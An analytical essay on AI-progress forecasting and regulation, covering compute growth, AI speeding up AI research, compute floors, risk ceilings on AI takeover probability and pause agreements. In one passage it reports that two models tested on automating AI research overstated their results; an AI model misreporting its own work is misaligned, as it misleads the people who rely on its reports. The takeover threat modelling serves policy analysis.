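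The project has also compared *AI 2027* with later events. In August 2026 it estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed, up from about 65 percent in its spring update. This is a real test, but the forecasters graded themselves, and the scenario was wrong about China's response in mid-2026. At 75 percent of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, closer to the old model's dates than to those of its corrected successor. The old model may have come close partly because its errors offset one another. The test also provides little evidence about the floors, because their effect depends on what happens after the Automated Coder.

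### Dates, delays and rankings

A law that took the floors' start date from the model would have been out of date within months. In spring 2025, Lifland's median settings would have given a start date of 2027 or 2028. That December they would have given the end of 2031, and the following spring the date would have moved forward again. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, counting legislation, funding and public consultation. Others replied that Congress can pass emergency laws within days. The Dodd-Frank financial reform took only 15 months to pass after the 2008 crisis, but Kokotajlo's median moved by about that much in a single quarter.

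The project avoids part of this problem by tying the start of aggressive slowing to the Automated Coder's arrival. It would also adjust the floors to measured capabilities, and start the safety floor at about 5 percent before raising it. IFP, a think tank, likewise proposes shifting compute towards customers or safety only if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. Such rules depend much less on forecasts, but they need a milestone that auditors can recognise in time. The project warns that by the time everyone agrees the Automated Coder has arrived, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. Forecasts are still useful for deciding when to train auditors and test the rules.

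Some of the models' policy comparisons are more robust than their predicted dates. In both the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model, less compute for capability research means slower progress, so a stricter floor slows AI more than a looser one as long as companies comply. This holds whether the Automated Coder arrives in 2027 or 2035. However, the result is close to an assumption, since both models treat compute as an input to research.

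Whether the floors or the lag slow AI more is less certain, because it depends on how fast AI improves after automation. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines. In December he expected little new evidence on takeoff speed within a year, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than parameter values. He and Lifland also adjust the model's results by hand. Lifland raised the chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production. Adjustments towards a faster takeoff favour the lag over the floors.

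A ranking would not be enough for this proposal in any case. The project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, and it wants American companies to speed up again if they are about to lose their lead. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the floors would add six months or three years to the takeoff. That depends on the spillover from safety research, how much compute experiments need and how quickly AI's research judgement improves. The modellers had to rely largely on their own judgement for all three.

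## Measured compute, data and labour against the models' assumptions

Most simulations of AI progress, including the AI Futures Model and Kwa's simpler one, need numbers for developers' compute, the research labour of people and AI systems, and training data. Researchers have now measured some of these inputs, and some of the measurements differ a lot from the simulations' assumptions.

### Training runs, companies and the world's chips

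Many models assume that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, which matches the record of past training runs. According to Human Progress, the compute used to train notable AI systems has doubled roughly every six months since deep learning took off around 2010. For leading language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent range fourfold to sixfold), or a doubling about every five months.

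The supply of chips grows more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

Quarterly sales are a flow, whereas the chips in the world's data centres are a stock that has built up over years. When sales growth slows, growth in the stock slows later. Suppose that sales start at 1, grow sixfold in the next year and 2.5-fold in each year after that, and that nobody retires a chip:

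| Year | Sold this year | Total stock | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 15 | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 4 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 5 | 93.8 | 153.3 | 2.6-fold |

This helps explain why estimates of the stock's growth have fallen. Epoch AI's chip data from January 2026 gave average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while its *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold for the latest year. Using the older average as a forecast would have overestimated compute in every later year.

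The chip stock's total operations per second is also a poor guide to how many AI agents it can run, because a chip running a large language model spends much of its time fetching weights from memory and exchanging data with other chips. Epoch AI built an index that takes memory and communication into account, and found that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A simulation that assumes operations per second and agent capacity both grow 2.6-fold a year will underestimate agent capacity by a factor of 1.8 after one year and 3.1 after two.

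One company's compute can grow faster than the world's if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Compute grows faster than spending if each dollar buys more operations than it did the year before.

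This can't go on indefinitely, because a company that has a tenth of the world's compute, and grows it fourfold a year while the world's total grows 2.6-fold, would own all of it in a little over five years. Companies may run short of money sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would need savings or outside finance to keep building at that rate.

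A training run is only part of what a company does with its chips. The largest run can grow faster than the company's stock of chips for a while if developers give it a larger share or let it run longer, but it can also grow more slowly. Anthropic's spending rose fourfold a year, yet it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Modellers who tie the size of training runs to a company's total compute would have overestimated those runs.

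The assumed growth rate can move a forecast date by a year or more. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be 20 times as large. Developers would reach that size 22 months after Grok 4 if runs grew fivefold a year, 26 months after if they grew fourfold, and 39 months after if they grew only as fast as chip sales.

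### Can researchers make up for a lack of compute?

AI research needs people or AI systems to think of experiments and write code, and compute to run the experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much research gets done.

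The examples below use the AI Futures Model's formula for combining experimental compute K and labour L, with equal weights and an exponent ρ of (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is exactly 1, research effort is the square root of K × L. The table shows how effort grows if AI multiplies a laboratory's labour while its experimental compute stays the same:

| Labour multiplied by | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Effort, σ = 1 | Effort, σ = 2 |
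|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

If research inputs have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour alone can't more than double research effort. The AI Futures Model's central setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.87, which raises the limit to about 88-fold. The inputs are complements in both cases, so knowing whether the elasticity is above or below 1 isn't enough to predict how fast a takeoff would be.

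In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants. As compute gets cheaper relative to wages, laboratories should buy more of it per researcher, and the size of that increase reveals the elasticity. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a hundredfold rise in compute per researcher implies an elasticity of 2, while a rise of only about threefold implies 0.5.

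Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But leading models have grown much larger, and an experiment that was informative about a small model may be useless for a large one. They therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its largest models. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each operation has become cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

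The data can't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages. Their figures for research compute are the weakest. They had a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this fixes the number of large experiments in advance in the second version. The regression then measures only whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages were relatively high, which is a rather different question from the original one.

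The difference matters because Whitfill and Wu use the elasticity to work out when AI that replaces human researchers could set off explosive growth without additional chips. If the elasticity is above 1, this can happen as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, this happens only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers would also have produced explosive growth, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

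The elasticity also determines how well a limit on experiments works. If the laboratory with 100 times its original labour has its experimental compute cut to a tenth, its research effort falls by 12 percent with an elasticity of 2 and by 90 percent with an elasticity of 0.5.

However, AI systems that do research also run on chips. If a rule cuts compute tenfold both for experiments and for running these systems, and they supply nearly all the labour, research effort falls tenfold at any elasticity of substitution, because the formula has constant returns to scale. The compute floors that the AI Futures Project proposed would reduce compute for both uses, so their effect depends less on the elasticity than the effect of a rule limiting only large experiments.

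Some models leave out the compute bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* covers only how AI labour replaces human labour, and states that it doesn't describe when a shortage of training or experimental compute would stop a takeoff. A regulator should not use such a model to judge a limit on compute, even if its other parts fit the data well.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

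Whitfill and Wu's data come from a time when AI did little research. The most detailed evidence on the period since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 people. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they were from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3. thezvi quotes METR's summary at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

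The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, although it calls that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI multiplied its pace by about 1.7.

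The index may exaggerate the change because it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. Todd suspects in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it gives heavy weight to coding by AI agents, which is what Anthropic has worked on. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. But the estimate could be too low if automation is still speeding up.

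Few people had predicted a doubling. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 (thezvi). In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR later concluded that the company's public risk report from that month understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

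Surveys of researchers produce much larger numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier figure of 4 times, asking what exactly the question was and how long people had spent answering it. *My picture of the present in AI* gave an outside estimate that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6 in spring 2026.

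Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Under every standard economic model he tried, this implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. The result assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, which would be false if agents write longer programs for the same job. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

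Each researcher can become much more productive while the company's overall progress increases by less. If progress grows with the square root of labour, making every researcher four times as productive doubles progress. If researchers are 12 times as productive and progress has only doubled, the exponent on labour must be about 0.28. Good measurements of both gains would help to settle how far labour can replace compute, but so far only the company-wide gain has much evidence behind it.

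By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company credited the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and to organisational investment.

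A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may not contradict the October finding, since AI could be contributing a lot while other sources of progress contribute less, leaving the overall rate unchanged. But an interview is weaker evidence than an index, and neither shows what would have happened without AI.

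OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well agents performed when its researchers used them. From March to October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

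OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. In Kwa's model, losing 30 percent of compute would reduce research output by 17 to 27 percent. If the researchers judged correctly, the agents make research about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. That is lower than METR's figure for Anthropic, though people may find it hard to judge a hypothetical trade.

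AI models have done poorly in tests of whole research projects. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method and still did not fully solve the task.

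*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a test in which agents were given the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars in credits. The original authors reviewed and rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data, and they left more than half their budget for AI use unspent. Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have counted against the papers.

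These results are reasonably consistent if AI mainly speeds up work that somebody else has specified. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. In the AI Futures Model, progress depends on coding speed in the first stage and on research judgement in the later ones. The measured speedup is therefore evidence about the first stage, but the model's takeoff forecasts depend mostly on research judgement.

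Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a loop, each improvement would now lead to a further one 10 to 20 percent as large, and so on, adding only 11 to 25 percent to the original improvement. Naam made this estimate in September 2026, before METR's report, and says that better data are needed.

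### Data as an input

Many simulation models have no variable for data. They calculate capability from training compute and efficiency, and treat better data as higher efficiency. This is convenient because modellers can observe that an AI system reached a certain score with less compute, but often can't tell how much of the gain came from a better algorithm and how much from better data.

The shortcut causes errors if one source of gains stops. Suppose, hypothetically, that efficiency rises sixfold a year and that data and algorithms each contribute a factor of about 2.4. If data stopped improving, then two years later a developer capped at 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, instead of 3.6 × 10²⁵. A simulation that extrapolates total efficiency would not reflect the slowdown until after it had happened.

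*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats data separately. In its model, experimental compute and the compute for running AI both help produce better algorithms, while data help produce capability. A shortage of data, human labour or either kind of compute can weaken the feedback from more capable AI to faster research. This is a better structure, but its parameters still need numerical estimates.

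Human text is the most studied part of the supply. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. We can convert this stock to compute using the rules of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight per token and that an efficient run uses about 20 tokens per weight.

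| Training compute | Tokens needed | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8 trillion | 0.6% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 58 trillion | 19% |
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 300 trillion | 100% |

Text would run out at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP under the lowest estimate of the stock of text, and at 3 × 10²⁹ under the highest. Both figures are above the caps in the international proposals, so a shortage of text wouldn't make those caps safer. The shortage would matter for a simulated path that continues to 10²⁸ FLOP and beyond. Developers who train small models on unusually large amounts of text would reach the limit with less compute.

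Developers can also produce text with AI. Writing a trillion tokens with a model of 100 billion weights takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of what MIRI's cap allows for a training run. Synthetic data can therefore partly make up for a shortage of text, but generating them requires more compute. How well they replace human text depends on the subject. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the output and discard the mistakes, but checking an essay or a judgement about strategy is much harder.

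Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text, and each task needs some way to score the result. The supply is hard to count because one task can yield many attempts and tasks differ greatly in value. Laboratories publish little about how many tasks they have. AI can help write new tasks, so the supply probably grows with AI labour, at least where scoring is easy.

The best recent evidence on all these inputs is indirect. METR had access to figures on data efficiency at Anthropic and saw no sign that a lack of data, experimental compute, training compute or algorithmic ideas would stop progress within 12 months. METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and that it isn't confident in its current view. The finding also covers only one company for one year, while many simulations cover a decade.

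### Why better measurements are hard to get

Compute, data and labour have all grown at once, so their separate effects on research are hard to measure. If a laboratory's compute and research effort quadruple every year while its labour doubles, effort could be proportional to compute alone or to labour times the square root of compute (2 × 2 = 4). Both formulas fit every past year perfectly. But if a regulator cuts compute to a tenth and labour stays the same, the first predicts research at a tenth of its former pace and the second at about a third.

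In real data, it is also hard to separate the effects of inputs that change together. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and that the company linked the rise to both wider use of its coding agent and more compute. Epoch AI had a similar difficulty when it studied the recent acceleration in capabilities. Developers had begun to use long written reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer within the same few months, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

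A laboratory could separate the effects of compute and labour by experiment, for instance by giving randomly chosen teams less compute for a few months and measuring how much less they achieve. This would slow the laboratory's progress, and a small cut for a few teams might not predict the effect of a large cut for everyone. It would still be much better evidence than the survey in which OpenAI's researchers only imagined the trade.

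Laboratories also withhold their best evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that KSL quoted, he defended the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is fair, but the redactions leave outside modellers without the numbers they most need. A regulator with a legal right to the full report would be in a better position than they are.

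More access would not help with the period that matters most for takeoff, because no laboratory has fully automated its research. In the table of research effort, doubling labour multiplies effort by 1.3, 1.4 or 1.5, depending on the elasticity. Noisy data from a laboratory that had doubled its labour could fit all three elasticities. With 10,000 times the labour, the same elasticities multiply effort by 2, 100 and 2,550.

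### Errors of months and errors of direction

Most of the gaps between measured and assumed compute change when events in the models happen, not whether they happen. The AI Futures Project's floors are an example. If a company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as Kwa assumes, it recovers from a fivefold cut in about 20 months. If compute grows threefold a year, as OpenAI's spending does, recovery takes 18 months. At Anthropic's fourfold rate it takes 14, so the floors still slow the company down, but for half a year less than under Kwa's assumption.

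Uncertainty about AI's contribution to research has a similar effect over the next few years. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold safety margin lasts 30 months. If AI doubled that rate on a logarithmic scale, the margin would last 15 months, and across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times faster, it would last 10 to 23 months. This assumes that efficiency speeds up as much as capability does, which METR's public evidence doesn't establish. A regulator can handle errors of this size by reviewing the threshold every few months.

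The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour can reverse the policy advice. If the two are strong complements, limiting experiments also slows the search for more efficient methods, so a training cap stays effective for longer. A chip shortage would then slow even a fully automated laboratory. If they are strong substitutes, AI researchers can keep finding better methods with small experiments, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict the use of AI in research.

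Growth in research judgement is in the same category, because it helps determine whether progress speeds up or slows down after automation. Data could belong there too if efficiency gains come mostly from a source that is running out, because a regulator could then leave a cap unchanged instead of lowering it every year.

| Assumption | Best measurement | Size of gap | Effect on a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
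| Training runs double every 6 months | About every 5 months for leading language models since 2020 | 1 month per doubling | Months |
| The supply of AI chips doubles every 6 months | Quarterly sales double every 9 months | 3 months per doubling | About a year for a 20-fold increase |
| One growth rate for all compute | 4.6-fold a year for running agents, 2.6-fold for raw compute | Factor of 1.8 after a year | Months |
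| A company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year | Spending grows 3-fold at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic | 15 to 54% more each year | 2 to 6 months off the delay from a floor |
| AI speeds up progress 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026 | About 2-fold at Anthropic (1.3 to 3), no significant speedup at Google DeepMind in October | From nothing to more than double | Months, while people still direct research |
| Elasticity between compute and labour of about 0.87 | 2.58 or −0.10, depending on the specification | On both sides of 1 | Can change its direction |
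| Data improve as part of efficiency | No shortage seen at Anthropic for the next 12 months, with low confidence | Unknown | Months, or its direction if good data run out |
| AI's research judgement keeps improving after full automation | None | Unknown | Can change its direction |

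## Risk ceilings and pause lengths computed from a scenario

Compute floors restrict how a company uses its chips, but someone still has to estimate the remaining risk. The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly, if regulators could do it well. Outside assessors with employee-level access to a company would estimate the probability that the company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would require the company to keep that probability below a cap, for example 1 percent a month.

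### The arithmetic behind 1 percent

The project gives the inputs to this figure "for the sake of example" without showing the calculation. It assumes that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. It also assumes that there are three frontier companies, and that risk assessments could reduce that risk to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

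A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A total risk of 40 percent therefore corresponds to H = −ln 0.6 = 0.51, which a regulator can divide among companies and months:

0.51 / (3 companies × 18 months) = 0.95 percent per company per month

This matches the project's 1 percent. But the rule is supposed to slow companies down, and the project thinks the United States could accept about a year of delay. Over 30 months, the same total risk allows only 0.57 percent a month, and a cap of 1 percent would allow a total of 59 percent.

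The 40 percent is a guess at what the United States could achieve alone, not a level of risk the project finds acceptable. The project calls the cap enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Converted to an hourly rate, 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times the aviation limit.

Nobody could check the assessors' risk estimates against experience in time, because even a company at three times the cap would have a 70 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, compared with 89 percent for a company at the cap. The project notes that METR's risk report contains no quantitative estimates of risk, expects companies to press assessors for low figures, and warns that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it dislikes.

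### Gan's equations

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a full model on the same judgements. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a laboratory that divides its compute K among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability F rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 when AI dominates top human experts:

growth of F = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

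Here x is the share of compute that goes to capability research. With this exponent, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold during takeoff because better AI does research faster.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S:

growth of S = a × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05))

Here s is the share of compute used for safety, and a is the productivity of safety research, where 1 is the value Gan fitted. The last bracket equals 1 when the safety share is 5 percent and only 2.74 when all compute goes to safety, so extra safety compute has strongly diminishing returns.

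Capability and knowledge together determine the danger:

hazard rate = (h(F) + k(F) × growth of F) × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in existence, so it accumulates with time. The term with k(F) is the danger of moving to a stronger model. A given gain in capability adds the same danger however slowly the laboratory makes it. Knowledge reduces both terms in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

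| Basis | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Measured trend | Compute doubles every six months (the record of past training runs) |
| Judgement of the AI Futures Project | 18-month takeoff, 75 percent risk at full speed, 40 percent with risk assessments, three companies, one year of affordable delay |
| Assumed by Gan | Half of the hazard comes from h and half from k; three quarters of it falls in the upper half of the capability range; half of safety learning needs no compute; 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers |
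| Fitted to the judgements | Overall speed of research, overall size of the hazard, and safety research that removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard per month |

The only measured input is a trend in training runs, which Gan applies to all of a laboratory's compute. The division of compute can be compared with real accounts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that one frontier laboratory spent at least 73 percent of its 2026 compute budget on things other than paying customers, compared with 55 percent in the scenario. That difference is large enough to reverse the paper's conclusion about whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety.

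In the first paper, Gan labels each input by its origin, states that the numbers show what the AI Futures Project's example implies and "are not estimates", and proves the general results separately. A regulator who copied a cap from the paper would be ignoring that caveat. Calibration makes the model reproduce a set of expert guesses, so its agreement with them is not evidence that they are right.

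### A promise that needs a minimum of safety productivity

A regulator might want to promise that the hazard never exceeds a ceiling and that no advance in capability arrives more than a year late. Suppose the ceiling is c a month and the final model would have a hazard of h a month without any safety knowledge. Safety research must then reduce the hazard by a factor of h/c, which requires ln(h/c) units of knowledge. If the research can produce at most r units a month, takeoff must last at least ln(h/c) / r months.

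This holds whenever h is greater than c. If r could be arbitrarily close to zero, the minimum time has no upper limit, so nobody can promise both a ceiling and a deadline without first ruling out the possibility that safety research is very unproductive. The result depends on the form of the equations, in which only accumulated knowledge makes a given model safer. Even so, if safety research might achieve nothing, a regulator can't guarantee that a year of it will be enough.

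The required productivity of safety research depends on the scenario's values. There, h is 2.82 a month and c is 0.0492, a ratio of about 57, so the laboratory needs 4.05 units of knowledge. At Gan's fitted productivity, it can learn at most 0.236 units a month, so it needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. The two promises are therefore incompatible if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value.

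The fitted value of 8.3 percent a month depends on one guess and one interpretation. The guess is the project's claim that risk assessments would reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan interprets the assessments as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant. At that rate, a year of research cuts the full-speed hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02, and the total hazard of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

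If the project had guessed 60 percent instead, the same fit would give only 3.6 percent a month. With the ceiling unchanged and the hazards refitted to keep the risk at full speed at 75 percent, the laboratory would need at least 31.5 months, and no policy could then meet both commitments. The difference between 40 and 60 percent is well within the range of informed disagreement.

### Learning first, then repeating the research

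Gan's main policy is to spend a year on safety research alone and then repeat the full-speed path of capability research. Compute quadruples during that year, so the laboratory can match its original compute for capability research with one eighth of the total instead of one half, and put the other seven eighths into safety.

This policy keeps both promises if the productivity of safety research is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at that minimum and 2 percent at the fitted value, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Gan's results neither provide such a policy nor rule one out if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted value.

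The policy is not very sensitive to how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every nine months, as quarterly chip sales do, repeating the research a year late would take about one fifth of the total (0.5 × 2^(−12/9) = 0.20), leaving 80 percent for safety instead of 87.5 percent. Because of the diminishing returns, learning during this phase would be only 3 to 4 percent slower.

The result is more sensitive to whether compute grows at all. The model assumes compute grows 32-fold by month 30, but customers get nothing until then, and a company without customers would need outside funding to buy the chips. Gan lists the fixed growth of compute as a limitation, and puts the loss to customers at 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, that loss rises to 43 percent.

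Pause lengths depend just as much on the assumptions. At the fitted productivity, the least burdensome policy of this type needs only 7.5 months of learning, followed by development with about 40 percent of compute devoted to safety. If the laboratory pauses only capability research and then returns to its usual 5 percent for safety, it needs 17.2 months. If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff but half of what the laboratory learns early stops being useful, the laboratory needs 35.5 months.

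### What a ceiling does to total risk

Gan's ceiling of 0.0492 a month works out to 1.6 percent for each of three companies, close to the project's 1 percent. Both figures come from the same judgements, so their closeness is not independent support. Gan set the ceiling so that a laboratory slowing down just enough to stay within it would use exactly the one year of delay available.

Oddly, this method gives a lower risk ceiling when the assumed risk at full speed is lower because, as Gan notes, the hazard and the matching ceiling scale together. If we keep the fitted productivity of safety research, we can calculate the ceiling for other estimates of the risk. The first paper cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent.

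| Risk at full speed | Ceiling per company per month |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 0.34% |
| 10% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 0.06% |

The cap is based on what a year of delay can achieve, so it becomes stricter the less dangerous people think AI is. A cap based on how much total risk the public should tolerate would be the same whatever the full-speed risk was.

A monthly ceiling is also a poor guide to total risk. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months, total risk would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. At the fitted productivity, a laboratory that complies by slowing down only when it reaches the ceiling ends up with a total risk of 65 percent, while one that complies by learning first ends up with 2 percent.

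Gan compared several rules, each adjusted to use a year of delay, under different assumptions about safety research. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the starting risk of 75 percent. A negative number means the rule raises the risk.

| Assumption | Compute floors | Pause with safety research | Risk ceiling | Lag on models used for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 59 | 55 | 11 | 7 |
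| Safety research half as productive | 35 | 35 | −21 | −6 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 15 | 21 | −25 | −12 |
| Safety research scales with total compute | 71 | 68 | 74 | 36 |

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk ceiling would work better than the floors, because it would slow companies late in takeoff, when AI can help most with safety. In the main scenario of Gan's simulation, the floors do better. A month of safety research is equally productive throughout that scenario, so late delay mostly adds months spent with dangerous models. When safety research improves as compute grows, the ceiling does slightly better than the floors. Which policy is better therefore depends on how much safety research improves during takeoff, which nobody has measured.

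The comparison also puts the ceiling at some disadvantage, because a simulated laboratory responds to it only by slowing down. The project hopes that real companies would also switch to safer designs or withdraw a model that misbehaves.

One warning in the first paper doesn't depend on the scenario's numbers. If safety research produces nothing and existing models are dangerous, permanently reducing the share of compute for capability research raises the total risk, because the laboratory spends longer at every level of capability. Under those conditions, compute floors would add 5.4 percentage points to the total risk in the scenario.

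### How long an agreement could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two rival countries could sustain a joint pause. The question matters for *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project proposes an international agreement that includes a five-year pause.

In the model, one country is six months behind the other and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, since there would be less to copy as the gap closed. The leader would have those 12 months to notice a secret programme and respond. During a joint pause, capability stands still but compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. It would take 8.6 months if it started after a year of pause and 5.7 months if it started after two.

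Gan then gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for a secret programme that the rival never answers, and 1 for an open race. Inspectors who make m findings a month catch a secret programme within w months with probability 1 − e^(−m × w). Cheating doesn't pay if

m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)) = 0.383

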